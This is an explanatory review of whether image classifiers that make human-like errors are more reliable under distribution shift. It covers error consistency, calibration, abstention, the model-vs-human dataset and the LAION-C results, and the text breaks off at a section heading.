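# Does agreement with human visual perception predict the reliability of image classifiers under distribution shift?

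## What do agreement, reliability and distribution shift mean here?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "bear", "truck" or "clock". Engineers make one by training a neural network on labelled photographs, very often from ImageNet, a public collection with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Hospitals, carmakers and mapping agencies use classifiers on pictures that differ from the training photographs, for example because they were taken with another camera, in worse light or in snow. Accuracy tends to fall on such pictures, and the output may not show it, because the program keeps producing labels as before.

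Human sight copes well with rain, fog and bad photography. Some researchers therefore think that a classifier might be more reliable when its inputs change if it gets the same difficult pictures right, and the same ones wrong, as people do. But "agreement", "reliability" and even "predict" each have several meanings, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one meaning as evidence for another.

For each picture, the network computes one number per class, and a last step, the softmax, turns these numbers into positive scores that add up to one. The class with the highest score becomes the label, and that score serves as the classifier's confidence. A sharp photograph of a bear might get a score of 0.97 for "bear". If we gradually blur the photograph until only a dark smudge remains, the scores still add up to one at every step. The classifier therefore always gives a label, even when a person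 would say that the picture could be anything.

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) ran a blur series of this kind on photographs from 16 categories, including bears, and similar series with noise, low contrast and other distortions. When the noise was strong, one well-known network labelled almost every image "bottle".

Agreement concerns which images a classifier gets wrong, as well as how many. Two classifiers may each correctly label 80 of 100 blurred images of bears but fail on a different 20. If people fail on the same 20 as the first classifier, the first has the higher behavioural agreement. A common measure of this is error consistency (κ), which expresses how much more often two observers are both right or both wrong on the same images than their accuracies alone would produce. Other researchers measure representational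 alignment by comparing a network's internal representations with human similarity judgements or brain recordings. Neither kind of agreement proves that a network works the way people do. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) argues that similar errors are necessary for a similar strategy but not sufficient, since two sorting algorithms can always return the same list by different steps.

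### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the images a classifier was trained on and the images it is used on. An image whose statistics differ from those of the training images is out-of-distribution (OOD). A picture of a bear, for example, can differ from the training images in at least five ways.

| Kind of shift | What happens to the bear | Right response |
|---|---|---|
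| Synthetic corruption | Software blurs the photograph or adds noise | "Bear", until nobody could tell |
| Change of style | A pencil sketch takes the photograph's place | "Bear" |
| Natural change of setting | A camera catches the bear at night | "Bear" |
| Object outside the known classes | The animal is a wombat, and the list has no such class | No label |
| Adversarial alteration | Someone changes the pixels slightly in order to cause an error | "Bear" |

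*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, divides distribution shift into covariate shift, in which the appearance of the images changes but the categories stay the same, and semantic shift, in which new categories appear. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates the first with a system that performs worse at night even though the objects are familiar, and the second with a system that encounters a bicycle but has no class for it. Under covariate shift a correct label usually exists, so one can measure reliability by counting correct answers. When an image belongs to a new category, every available label is wrong, and the classifier should give none.

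The survey classifies both adversarial images and changes of style as covariate shift, but adversarial images need separate treatment because an attacker searches for the particular change that makes a given network fail. Fog isn't chosen to make the network fail, so good results on foggy images are weak evidence that a classifier will resist attacks.

What counts as a shift also depends on the training set. ImageNet-C, a widely used test set of corrupted ImageNet photographs, was built for networks trained on clean pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, looked for similar corruptions in LAION, a huge collection of web images, and found them easily. A network trained on LAION may already have processed many blurred animals, so its success on the blurred bear may reflect that exposure and be weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues therefore built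 six stranger distortions, including a mosaic that replaces each tile of the original with a small picture of matching colour.

Training on a type of image distortion can greatly improve a network's accuracy on it. In their 2018 experiments, Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on eight kinds of image at once but left out one kind of noise. Accuracy on that noise stayed at 11 to 14%, not far above the 6.25% expected from guessing among 16 categories. A network trained on exactly that noise scored above 70%.

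### The parts of reliability

*Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) defines reliability as a model's ability to work consistently across real-world settings, and tests it with ten types of task. Some of these measure how fast a model learns from new data. For a classifier already in use, the most important parts of reliability are accuracy under shift, calibration and abstention.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the simplest measure of reliability. If a classifier labels 60 of 100 blurred images of bears correctly, its OOD accuracy on them is 60%. Every error lowers the accuracy by the same amount, even one made with a confidence of 0.99.

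Calibration is the match between confidence and the rate of being right. Of all the answers that a well-calibrated classifier gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

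ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total number of answers. An ECE of 0.09 means that confidence differs from accuracy by an average of nine percentage points, in either direction.

Abstention means declining to give a label. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) formally sets out the standard scheme, in which the classifier answers only if its confidence reaches a threshold. The share of images it answers is its coverage. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should raise accuracy on the images it still answers. If a classifier is right on 80% of all images and its confidence ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, it could answer 80% of the images without error. At 90% coverage, its accuracy would be 0.80 / 0.90, or about 89%. Real classifiers fall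 short of this upper bound because they give some wrong answers higher confidence than some correct ones.

A classifier can do well on one of these parts and poorly on another. Calibration depends on the values of the confidence scores, while abstention depends on their order. A classifier that reported 80% confidence on every image and was right on 80% of them would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its scores to pick out the errors. Halving every score of a well-calibrated classifier would ruin its calibration but leave the order unchanged. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that rescaling confidence, the common repair for poor calibration, does little for abstention because it rarely changes how the images are ranked. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), the repair method with the best calibration overall made the ranking worse in most cases.

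High accuracy guarantees neither good calibration nor effective abstention. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compares several generations of networks on ImageNet. The newer ConvNeXt reached 86.2% accuracy with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer reached 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. ConvNeXt was underconfident, which is safer than being overconfident, but its confidence scores still matched its accuracy less closely. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) tests abstention across 523 ImageNet classifiers. One Vision Transformer reached 99% accuracy by answering only 47% of the images, but EfficientNet-V2-XL could not reach 99% however few images it answered.

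Hekler and colleagues found that as corruption grew, both older and newer networks became less accurate, but calibration worsened in the older ones and improved in the newer ones. The newer networks began underconfident, and corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy, so it cancelled part of their original calibration error. A falling ECE on blurred images therefore doesn't show that a classifier handles blur well.

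Abstention tends to become less effective under distribution shift. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports that classifiers fall further below the ideal ranking as corruption becomes more severe. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, declining the least confident 10% of cases improved accuracy less as the shift grew, and eventually not at all. For the most overconfident models, it reduced accuracy because the answers they discarded were more often correct than those they kept.

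### The model-vs-human data

Many comparisons between people and classifiers use one dataset, which Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues released with a software toolbox named model-vs-human in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). The data come from 17 experiments. Five of them each use one kind of unusual image: sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, photographs in the style of a painting, or "cue conflict" images, which show one object with the texture of another. Researchers compute shape bias from the cue conflict images. The other twelve experiments use photographs distorted by blur, noise, rotation, low contrast and similar changes, mostly in graded steps.

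The participants choose among 16 everyday categories, such as bear, chair and airplane, because few people can name a hundred breeds of dog. A network trained on ImageNet has 1,000 classes, 227 of which fall under the 16 categories. The toolbox averages the network's scores within each category and takes the category with the highest average as the network's answer. Averaging keeps "dog" from being chosen merely because ImageNet has so many breeds.

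In the 2018 protocol, which the later experiments follow closely, each trial shows a small square for 300 milliseconds to fix the participant's gaze, then the image for 200 milliseconds, then a patch of noise, called the mask, for another 200. The participant has 1.5 seconds to click on a category. In the later experiments, 90 observers completed 85,120 trials in a darkened laboratory, with four people in each of the twelve distortion experiments and between five and ten in each of the others. Studies of perception commonly use few people and many trials per person. Several observers saw exactly the same images, which is necessary for comparing individual errors and was not the case in the 2018 data.

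The data are limited as evidence about reliability because they cover accuracy and patterns of error but include very little about abstention. Participants had no "don't know" button and were told to guess when unsure. The benchmark scores also leave out conditions in which people average below 20% correct, which is about the point where declining to answer becomes sensible. For blur, the excluded conditions are the two strongest filters, with standard deviations of 15 and 40 pixels.

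Geirhos and colleagues showed each image for only 200 milliseconds because they wanted to put people in a position comparable to that of the networks, most of which process an image in a single forward pass. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) reports that under natural conditions the eyes jump to a new point roughly every 200 to 250 milliseconds, so 200 milliseconds allows about one glance. The mask then interrupts further processing in the brain, in particular the signals that later visual areas send back to earlier ones.

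People achieve most of their accuracy on ordinary objects at a glance. In the 2014 study, accuracy at 100 milliseconds was 92% of accuracy at two seconds. People often need longer for hard images. *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion* (2017) reports that a mask severely impairs recognition of partly hidden objects. In *What takes the brain so long* (2020), performance on image fragments just large enough to recognise kept improving beyond two seconds. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, gave people two labels to choose from and found 98.9% accuracy with unlimited time. With 40 or 150 milliseconds, accuracy dropped towards that of the image-only networks, the best of which scored 70.1%.

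Agreement with the model-vs-human observers is therefore agreement with people who saw each image only briefly and made some mistakes that another second would have corrected. Longer viewing has drawbacks too. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that beyond 200 milliseconds people move their eyes several times and begin to reason about the image, and that the few remaining errors come largely from lapses of attention. Viewing times vary between studies (participants in the LAION-C study had 2.5 seconds per image), and a result from one viewing time may not hold for another.

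### Three meanings of "predict"

"Agreement predicts reliability" can mean, first, that the two rise together across models. This can be tested by measuring both in a varied set of classifiers and computing the correlation. Variety matters because similar classifiers provide less independent evidence than the same number of dissimilar ones. Of the 52 networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested in 2021, for example, 24 were standard designs trained on ImageNet. The correlation can also depend on the images. In that study, accuracy and error consistency rose together almost perfectly in five experiments but not in the other twelve.

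A correlation may be all that a buyer needs who has agreement scores and nothing else. Usually, though, the buyer also has accuracy figures, which are cheap to obtain once the images have labels. The claim of interest is then that agreement adds information once accuracy is known. In its simplest form the test is a regression,

reliability = a + b × accuracy + c × agreement + error,

and it asks whether the agreement term improves the forecast for classifiers that played no part in the fitting. Two classifiers with equal accuracy and unequal agreement should differ in reliability, and in the expected direction. The outcome depends on which accuracy goes into the equation. Agreement might add something to accuracy on ordinary test photographs and nothing to accuracy on a handful of corrupted ones.

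The third meaning is that making a classifier more human-like makes it more reliable. A correlation or regression across existing models cannot establish this, because something else may cause both agreement and reliability. Training on more images is an obvious candidate, since larger training sets went with higher OOD accuracy and error consistency in the 2021 study. The right test is to raise agreement in one copy of a classifier, leave a second copy unchanged, and compare the two under shift. Ideally, a third copy would receive a change of similar size unrelated to human perception, to check whether any extra training would have helped.

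Such an experiment can give a result opposite to the correlation. When Wolff and colleagues blurred the test images before passing them to a large network, the network's error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, but its OOD accuracy fell from 78% to 72%.

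## Why might agreement with people be a sign of a trustworthy classifier?

Engineers cannot test a classifier on every kind of image it will meet. They can try fog, blur and night scenes, but a camera on a car will eventually record something nobody thought of. An indirect sign of how the classifier will perform on such images would be valuable. *VisAlign* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) makes the most direct case for using agreement with people as that sign. It argues that because engineers have little manual control over how a deep network combines features, similarity between the model and people "can be a proxy measure for safe behavior".

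The reasoning behind this proposal is spread over several papers. Put together, it has four steps:

1. People recognise objects under many kinds of distortion.
2. A classifier that makes the same mistakes as people probably uses the same visual features.
3. Those features will keep working on kinds of image that nobody has tested.
4. When such a classifier does fail, people can foresee the failure more easily.

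### From human sight to predictable failures

There is good evidence that people cope well with everyday distortions. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, tested 7,718 people on 14 common corruptions and found no network that matched them across the whole range from clean to ruined images. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the model-vs-human data and found that people scored above chance in 54 of 65 distorted conditions. Human accuracy fell gradually on every distortion and varied less between distortions than model accuracy, since a network might beat people on one distortion and fail badly on another.

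Xu and colleagues link this steadiness to visual features, the properties of an image that a system uses to tell classes apart, such as the outline of an ear or the texture of fur. In their data, one participant's mistakes predicted another participant's answers better than they predicted any model's. They infer that people share more features with one another than with models. A model with human-like errors is probably using the features that keep human sight steady, while a model with very different errors may depend on brittle ones. Blur, for example, removes fur texture long before it removes the outline of a bear. A classifier that relies on outlines should also manage a picture taken through a dirty window, even if nobody tested it on such pictures. Extending the argument to untested distortions goes beyond the data, which cover only a fixed set, and the 2026 paper presents it as a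 likely interpretation.

Human-like errors may be easier for a classifier's users to accept and foresee. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025) describes two imaginary systems of almost equal accuracy, one that labels bears as cats and another that labels them as books. Most people would find the first mistake easier to accept. The 2026 paper, by an overlapping team, adds that human-like errors make a model more predictable because its failures mirror the limits of human sight. A driver in thick fog distrusts their own eyes and can extend the same distrust to the car's camera, but they get no warning if the camera's software fails because of noise too faint for them to see. This is plausible, but the 2026 study did not ask anyone to predict a model's mistakes.

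Lee and colleagues give a further reason, which is that people sometimes abstain. People who see a picture with none of the listed objects usually decline to name one, and as a picture gets darker or blurrier they waver between the right label and no label. A classifier that did the same, instead of always giving a label, would make fewer confident errors whatever features it used. This reason therefore doesn't depend on inferring features from errors.

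### If a person can see it, the system should too

Safety engineers have turned a related idea into a rule that software can check. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) require that if a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the system's decision either. They reason that machine vision takes over jobs people normally do, such as driving, so drivers' eyesight is a natural minimum standard.

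To apply the rule, they first need a scale for how much a distortion changes a picture. They use

Δv = 1 − VIF,

where VIF, or visual information fidelity, is an established score for how much of the original's visual information survives. Changes that people cannot see, or that improve the picture, count as zero. A value near one means that almost nothing survives.

They then measured how much change people tolerate. About 2,000 online participants saw images for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they showed a car. For each of eight distortions, the researchers sorted the images by Δv and found the value at which human accuracy fell significantly below accuracy on the originals. This was 0.98 for defocus blur, 0.84 for frost and 0.48 for random colour changes. A classifier meets the frost requirement if its accuracy on frosted images with a Δv of up to 0.84 is no lower than its accuracy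 on clean ones. A second form of the requirement needs no correct labels, because it checks only whether the classifier's answers stay the same.

Hu and colleagues set a strict standard by requiring 95% confidence that a network loses no accuracy under noise that people tolerate. ResNet50, a widely used network, lost an estimated 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. The upper limit of the estimate was 0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61, or about 1.5 points, so the network failed.

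This rule requires a classifier to maintain its own level of accuracy within the range of image changes that people can tolerate. It differs from behavioural agreement because the classifier doesn't have to make the same mistakes as people. In a small illustration in the paper, ResNet50 meets the accuracy requirement for brightness by classifying one picture in three correctly both before and after the change. A classifier that could still recognise cars in images altered far beyond the point where people can would also pass. The rule supports the view that a classifier should be at least as robust as a person, but gives no reason to prefer one that shares people's errors.

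### Do shared errors reveal shared features?

Two systems can give the same answers using different methods, as the two sorting algorithms show. A more specific problem with images is that some are hard for everyone.

Part of the agreement that researchers measure between models and people may reflect only which images are difficult. Suppose that half the images in a test are easy and half are hard. Two observers use entirely different features, and each labels 95% of the easy images and 45% of the hard ones correctly. Within each half, their errors are unrelated. Both have an overall accuracy of 70%, so by chance they would both be right or both be wrong on 58% of the images. They actually do so on 70.5%, because both do badly on the hard half. This gives an error consistency of about 0.30, even though they use different features. When Li and colleagues compared models with people on LAION-C,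 the highest value was about 0.45.

Xu and colleagues (2025) raise this problem and propose looking at which wrong answers are given. They compare this to marking a multiple-choice exam. Two students may both miss a question simply because it was hard. If they keep choosing the same wrong option, they may share a misunderstanding, though the question could also be misleading. In the 2026 data, for example, when contrast was very low, people agreed closely on which pictures they could not recognise but hardly at all on what to call them.

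Agreement can also disappear as images get harder. In the 2026 study, convolutional networks, which build up their answer from small local patches, made more human-like errors than vision transformers under mild distortion. Under severe distortion, the transformers' errors were more human-like, and with strong blur or noise the error consistency between convolutional networks and people was close to zero. Xu and colleagues suggest that texture and shape usually occur together in photographs, so a network that uses fur and a person who uses outlines will both answer "bear" until a distortion removes one cue and leaves the other. They add that people may also use texture when the distortion is mild, in which case the agreement at that level would be real but limited.

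Under either explanation, human-like errors on slightly blurred photographs are weak evidence of how a classifier will handle badly blurred ones, and even weaker evidence of how it will handle untested kinds of image. Agreement is stronger evidence of shared features when it holds across many distortions and levels of difficulty, and when the classifier and people also choose the same wrong labels.

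### Models that outperform people

Copying human sight makes most sense if people are the best recognisers available, but on some distortions they no longer are. Li and colleagues applied the six distortions of LAION-C, at five strengths each, to 273 photographs from each of 16 broad categories. They chose the strengths so that at the highest one either people or a medium-sized vision transformer could only guess. They ran 58 models on the images and collected 11,400 answers from 19 people in a laboratory. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five strengths, for the people and for EVA-G, a large vision transformer that had the highest overall score.

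| Distortion | EVA-G | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small pictures | 48.8 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Picture redrawn in short vertical lines | 53.6 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Strips and colours shifted sideways | 70.8 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Checkerboard of light and dark squares | 97.2 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric shapes on top | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Patches of other pictures on top | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
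| All six | 67.5 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

Each participant saw only two of the distortions, so the "best person" in the last row is a composite of several people. People did about as well as the network, or better, when the distortion broke up the whole picture. The network was ahead when the brightness changed or objects were mostly hidden. Two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, also beat the average person, scoring 54.1% and 50.2%. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 19.9%.

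These results weaken the argument for agreement in two ways. First, they show that a classifier can be robust to strange distortions while making quite different mistakes from people. Second, they show that some disagreement is a good sign, because a model that correctly labels images people get wrong must disagree with them on those images. Li and colleagues conclude that better performance on such images now indicates less human-like vision.

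It is less clear how the models do it, because Li and colleagues did not establish which cues each model uses. At the highest strength, the shapes and patches cover more than 90% of the object, and they think the models use the background. A network could identify a hidden bear from the forest around it. This works on ordinary photographs, where bears are usually in forests, but would fail for a bear in a car park. Some of the models' lead over people may therefore rest on the kind of brittle feature that motivates the argument for agreement. Li and colleagues are more optimistic, because they think the best models combine many cues and no longer depend on any single one.

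Lee and colleagues answer the objection in an appendix to *VisAlign*. They argue that once corruption has turned a picture into pure noise or a black rectangle, any label is based on noise, so the model should stop answering somewhere before then. No general formula can determine where it should stop, because that depends on the object, the corruption and the particular photograph. They therefore propose asking people, and setting the model's target to the share of people who recognise the object.

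Lee and colleagues also consider an elephant in a dark room. An experimenter could let a machine guess what was there, then turn up the lights to check. A machine that kept guessing correctly where people could not would have shown superhuman sight. But a classifier in use has only a single still image, and nobody can turn up the lights to check its guess. They suggest testing in stages, as with a new drug. A model would first have to show that it behaves safely by human standards, and only then would researchers test its superhuman abilities on separate images.

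The reply works for pictures that contain nothing useful, but people's failure to recognize a picture is poor evidence that it contains nothing useful. When Li and colleagues trained a large transformer on images with the LAION-C distortions, its accuracy on photographs covered with patches rose from 24.6% to 67.4%, nearly twice the score of the best person. Those photographs evidently still contained information that people could not use. Developers who have the clean originals can also check how often the model is right on images that people get wrong, and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Human-level abstention is most useful as a rule for shifts where nobody has been able to make that check.

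### When a person checks the answers

People review the output of many classifiers. Mistakes that a classifier shares with its reviewer can do harm, because the reviewer is unlikely to catch an error that they would have made themselves.

Suppose a classifier and a reviewer label the same 1,000 images, and each makes 100 errors. If their labels differ, a second look always finds the correct one. When both are wrong, we assume they chose the same wrong label, so nobody notices the error.

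| Images that both get wrong | Error consistency (κ) | Second looks | Errors left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 180 | 10 |
| 50 | 0.44 | 100 | 50 |
| 80 | 0.78 | 40 | 80 |

The classifier is 90% accurate in every row. Higher agreement saves the reviewer work but leaves more errors in place.

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* explains that the interesting case is when a person assisted by an AI does better than either the person or the AI alone. This benefit is usually called *complementarity*. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) looked for it in image classification in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. They collected answers from people and several convolutional networks on 4,800 noisy images, and the people also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They then used a statistical model to combine the answers of two observers, whether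 people or networks, and to estimate how strongly the observers' underlying confidence was correlated. The correlation was about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks, but only about 0.4 between a person and a network.

The lower correlation helps because the second opinion contains more that is new. In the model's mathematics, two equally capable observers with correlation ρ produce a combined signal that is

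√(2 / (1 + ρ))

times as strong as that of one observer alone. With a correlation of 0.7 the gain is about 8%, and with 0.4 it is about 20%. Mixed pairs of a person and a network indeed tended to be more accurate than pairs of people or pairs of networks, especially when the images were very noisy.

Making different errors is not enough, however, if one observer is much weaker than the other. The human-machine pair did not always beat two people when the machine was AlexNet, an old and comparatively inaccurate network. A weaker model can still help a person who would otherwise work alone. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) reports that combined answers were more accurate and better calibrated than either source alone, even when the model was less accurate than the person.

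In both studies, software combined the human and AI judgments, and real reviewers may use advice less well. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives that overlap between what the person and the AI know always reduces the benefit if the person weighs the AI's advice perfectly. The effects of overlap are more complicated when the person weighs the advice imperfectly.

Defenders of agreement can reply that reviewers often know when a picture is hard. In the examples Steyvers and colleagues show of images that were hard for people but not for machines, people's confidence was low as well as their accuracy. A reviewer in doubt can ask for another photograph, so a shared error does the most damage when the reviewer is confident. This reply favours a classifier that is uncertain about the same images as people, but not necessarily one that makes the same mistakes.

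Whether it is better to mistake a bear for a cat or for a book also depends on whether a person checks the output. A reviewer would notice a bear labelled "book" but might miss one labelled "cat" in bad light. In a car that brakes by itself, nobody can review the label in time, and mistaking one animal for another may well be the safer error. Human-like mistakes are therefore more desirable in a classifier that works alone than in one whose output a person checks.

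### Images that need specialist knowledge

The argument assumes that people are good at the task. That is reasonable for bears and cars, which people learn to recognise in childhood, but more doubtful for medical scans. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* compares radiologists with deep networks on breast images blurred to varying degrees. For soft tissue lesions, the networks were sensitive to a range of fine detail that made no difference to the radiologists. This conclusion held when the researchers left out the mildest levels of blur, so it was not simply a result of blur too slight for the radiologists to notice.

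Such a network would show low agreement with experts, but we could not tell from that alone whether it is unreliable. The fine detail might be a sign of disease, or it might reflect something irrelevant, such as the type of scanner.

Some evidence suggests that fine detail in mammograms does contain signs of cancer. In *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, Raat and Evans (2023) showed 34 expert radiologists unaltered mammograms and versions with the coarse structure filtered out. Some of the images came from women who had no visible lesion yet but developed cancer two to three years later. Two of the four filters significantly improved the radiologists' performance on these early images. The other two made overall performance worse, and the helpful filters were not adjacent in strength, so the result needs repeating. It also concerns a different kind of case from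 the soft tissue lesions. Still, it suggests that radiologists miss useful information when they view mammograms in the ordinary way, and a network trained to agree with them could learn to ignore it too.

One could keep human agreement as the standard and ask specialists instead of the public, but this quickly becomes expensive. To estimate what share of people would give a certain answer, with a margin of error ξ, Lee and colleagues use approximately

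n ≥ 4p(1 − p) / ξ²,

where n is the number of people to ask and p is the expected share. For chest X-rays with 14 possible diseases and a margin of five percentage points, they calculate that each image would need at least 107 radiologists. That figure assumes that each disease attracts one fourteenth of the answers. For an image on which radiologists split evenly, the same formula gives 400.

In medicine, researchers can also judge a classifier by whether patients develop the disease, a standard that does not depend on anyone's eyesight. Raat and Evans, for example, knew which women with normal-looking mammograms later developed cancer. Where such records exist, researchers can score a classifier against these outcomes, even on images that every radiologist would have misread.

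## How is agreement with human judgement measured?

The simplest way to measure agreement is to count how often a model gives the same answer as people. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) does this for silhouettes of objects. It takes the most common answer of ten observers for each image and calculates the share of images on which the model gives that answer. If most observers mistook a bear's silhouette for a dog's, the model gets credit only for answering "dog". The study measures accuracy separately, and the two scores diverged.

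A simple count like this is hard to interpret when accuracy is high. If a person and a model are each right on 95% of the images, they must give the same answer on at least 90% of them, however different their mistakes are. Many studies therefore use error consistency, which corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

### Error consistency

To calculate error consistency (κ), researchers first mark every answer as right or wrong. Suppose a person and a model label the same 100 images, and the person is right on 72 and the model on 78.

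| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 62 | 10 | 72 |
| Person wrong | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

They are both right or both wrong on 62 + 12 = 74 images, so the observed overlap, p_obs, is 0.74. If their errors were unrelated, the expected overlap would be

p_exp = 0.72 × 0.78 + 0.28 × 0.22 = 0.623.

Error consistency is the overlap beyond chance, divided by the most that there could have been:

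κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp) = (0.74 − 0.623) / (1 − 0.623) ≈ 0.31.

Cohen's kappa (κ), which psychologists and doctors have long used to check whether two raters agree, can also compare a classifier's mistakes with a person's. A κ of one means that both are right and wrong on exactly the same images. Zero means that their mistakes overlap no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means that each tends to be right where the other is wrong.

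Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give κ a more intuitive meaning. If the model copied the person's result, right or wrong, on some share of the images and answered independently on the rest, κ would equal the share copied, provided the two had the same accuracy. In the example, their accuracies differ slightly, and the share is about 29%. Larger differences in accuracy also limit how high κ can go.

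The first study, *Beyond Accuracy*, compared sixteen standard ImageNet networks with people and found a κ close to zero on line drawings and on cue conflict images. The networks were more consistent with one another than people were with other people. Newer models agree with people more. On the model-vs-human data, Wolff and colleagues give the previous record as 0.31, held by Imagen, an image generator that other researchers had used as a classifier. OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, an existing large network that Wolff and colleagues tested on blurred images, reached 0.37. The toolbox calculates these figures by averaging κ over the observers at each strength of a distortion, then over the strengths, and finally over the 17 experiments.

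### Which wrong label?

Error consistency does not depend on which wrong label each observer chose. In the example, κ would be 0.31 whether the model gave the same wrong answer as the person on all 12 images that both got wrong or on none of them. In 2025, Xu and colleagues proposed two measures that take the choice of wrong label into account.

Misclassification agreement looks only at the images that both observers get wrong and applies Cohen's formula to the labels they chose:

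MA = (p̃_o − p̃_e) / (1 − p̃_e).

Here p̃_o is the share of these images on which they chose the same wrong label, and p̃_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each used each label. If the person and the model chose the same label on 6 of the 12 images, and the share expected by chance is 10%, the misclassification agreement is (0.5 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or about 0.44. Twelve images are very few for this calculation, and more accurate observers will share fewer errors.

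Class-level error divergence doesn't require the two observers to see the same images. For each class, researchers count which wrong labels an observer gives. A person might call 60% of the bears they get wrong "dog" and 40% "cat". Researchers then compare this distribution with the model's, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The total is

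CLED = Σ w_i × JSD(π_i^A, π_i^B),

where π_i^A is the distribution of observer A's wrong labels for class i, and w_i is the share of all the errors that fall in that class. A low value means similar mistakes. The measure works even for old models whose individual answers nobody kept, as long as a table of their confusions survives. Its drawback is that two observers can have identical tables while failing on entirely different bears.

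The same measure can compare people's mistakes under different distortions, because it works across different images. Xu and colleagues (2026) did this and found that difficulty affected people's mistakes more than the type of distortion did. Mild blur and mild noise often led to more similar mistakes than mild blur and severe blur.

Error consistency (κ) and misclassification agreement can lead to different conclusions about how similar two systems are. In their 2025 study, Xu and colleagues calculated both for pairs of networks on 14 of the 17 model-vs-human image sets. They compared the two measures using rank correlation, which is 1 when the measures put the pairs in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.36 to 0.73 within 13 of the sets, but was −0.23 when all 14 were pooled. Heavily distorted images tended to produce high κ and low misclassification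 agreement, and easy images the reverse, so pooling them hid the positive relationship within each set. Xu and colleagues suspect that κ is high on the heavily distorted images because those sets contain few images that only one of the two systems can recognise, rather than because the systems share a strategy.

They also checked whether networks with similar errors have similar internal representations, using centred kernel alignment, a standard measure of how similarly two networks represent a set of images. The table shows the range of rank correlations between centred kernel alignment and each behavioural measure across the same 14 image sets.

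| Behavioural measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Error consistency | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Misclassification agreement | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| Class-level error similarity | 0.20 | 0.78 |

Class-level error similarity is the divergence reversed, so higher values mean more similar errors. The 0.08 comes from ordinary colour photographs, where average accuracy was 98% and there were hardly any shared errors to compare. On the other images, the lowest misclassification agreement was 0.41.

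Similar errors are therefore fairly good evidence of similar representations when both systems are networks. Xu and colleagues had no brain recordings from people viewing these images, so they compared internal representations only between networks. These comparisons do not establish that a network with human-like errors represents images as people do, and the researchers call for further studies on that point.

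All these measures use only the final label. In *VisAlign*, Lee and colleagues instead use the Hellinger distance to compare a model's score for each label with the share of people who chose it.

### Shape bias

Shape bias comes from the cue conflict images, such as a picture with the outline of a bear and the texture of a clock. It is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

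shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People have a shape bias of about 0.96. The calculation discards every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture, so an inaccurate model can get a high score, as Wolff and colleagues point out. Suppose one model sees 1,200 of these images and gives 700 shape answers, 300 texture answers and 200 others. Its shape bias is 0.70. A second model gives 57 shape answers, 3 texture answers and 1,140 others. Its shape bias is 0.95, almost the same as a person's, although it named the shape in fewer than 5% of the images.

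Shape bias can also rise while other kinds of agreement fall. As Wolff and colleagues increasingly blurred the test images, this network's shape bias rose at every step, because blur removes texture, but its error consistency (κ) rose at first and then began to fall. A large difference in shape bias also doesn't imply a large difference in error consistency. Imagen had a shape bias of 0.99 and the network tested without blur had 0.60, but their error consistencies were 0.31 and 0.28. Shape bias is best understood as a preference between two cues, and it means little unless we also know how often the model named either of them.

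### Similarity judgements and brain recordings

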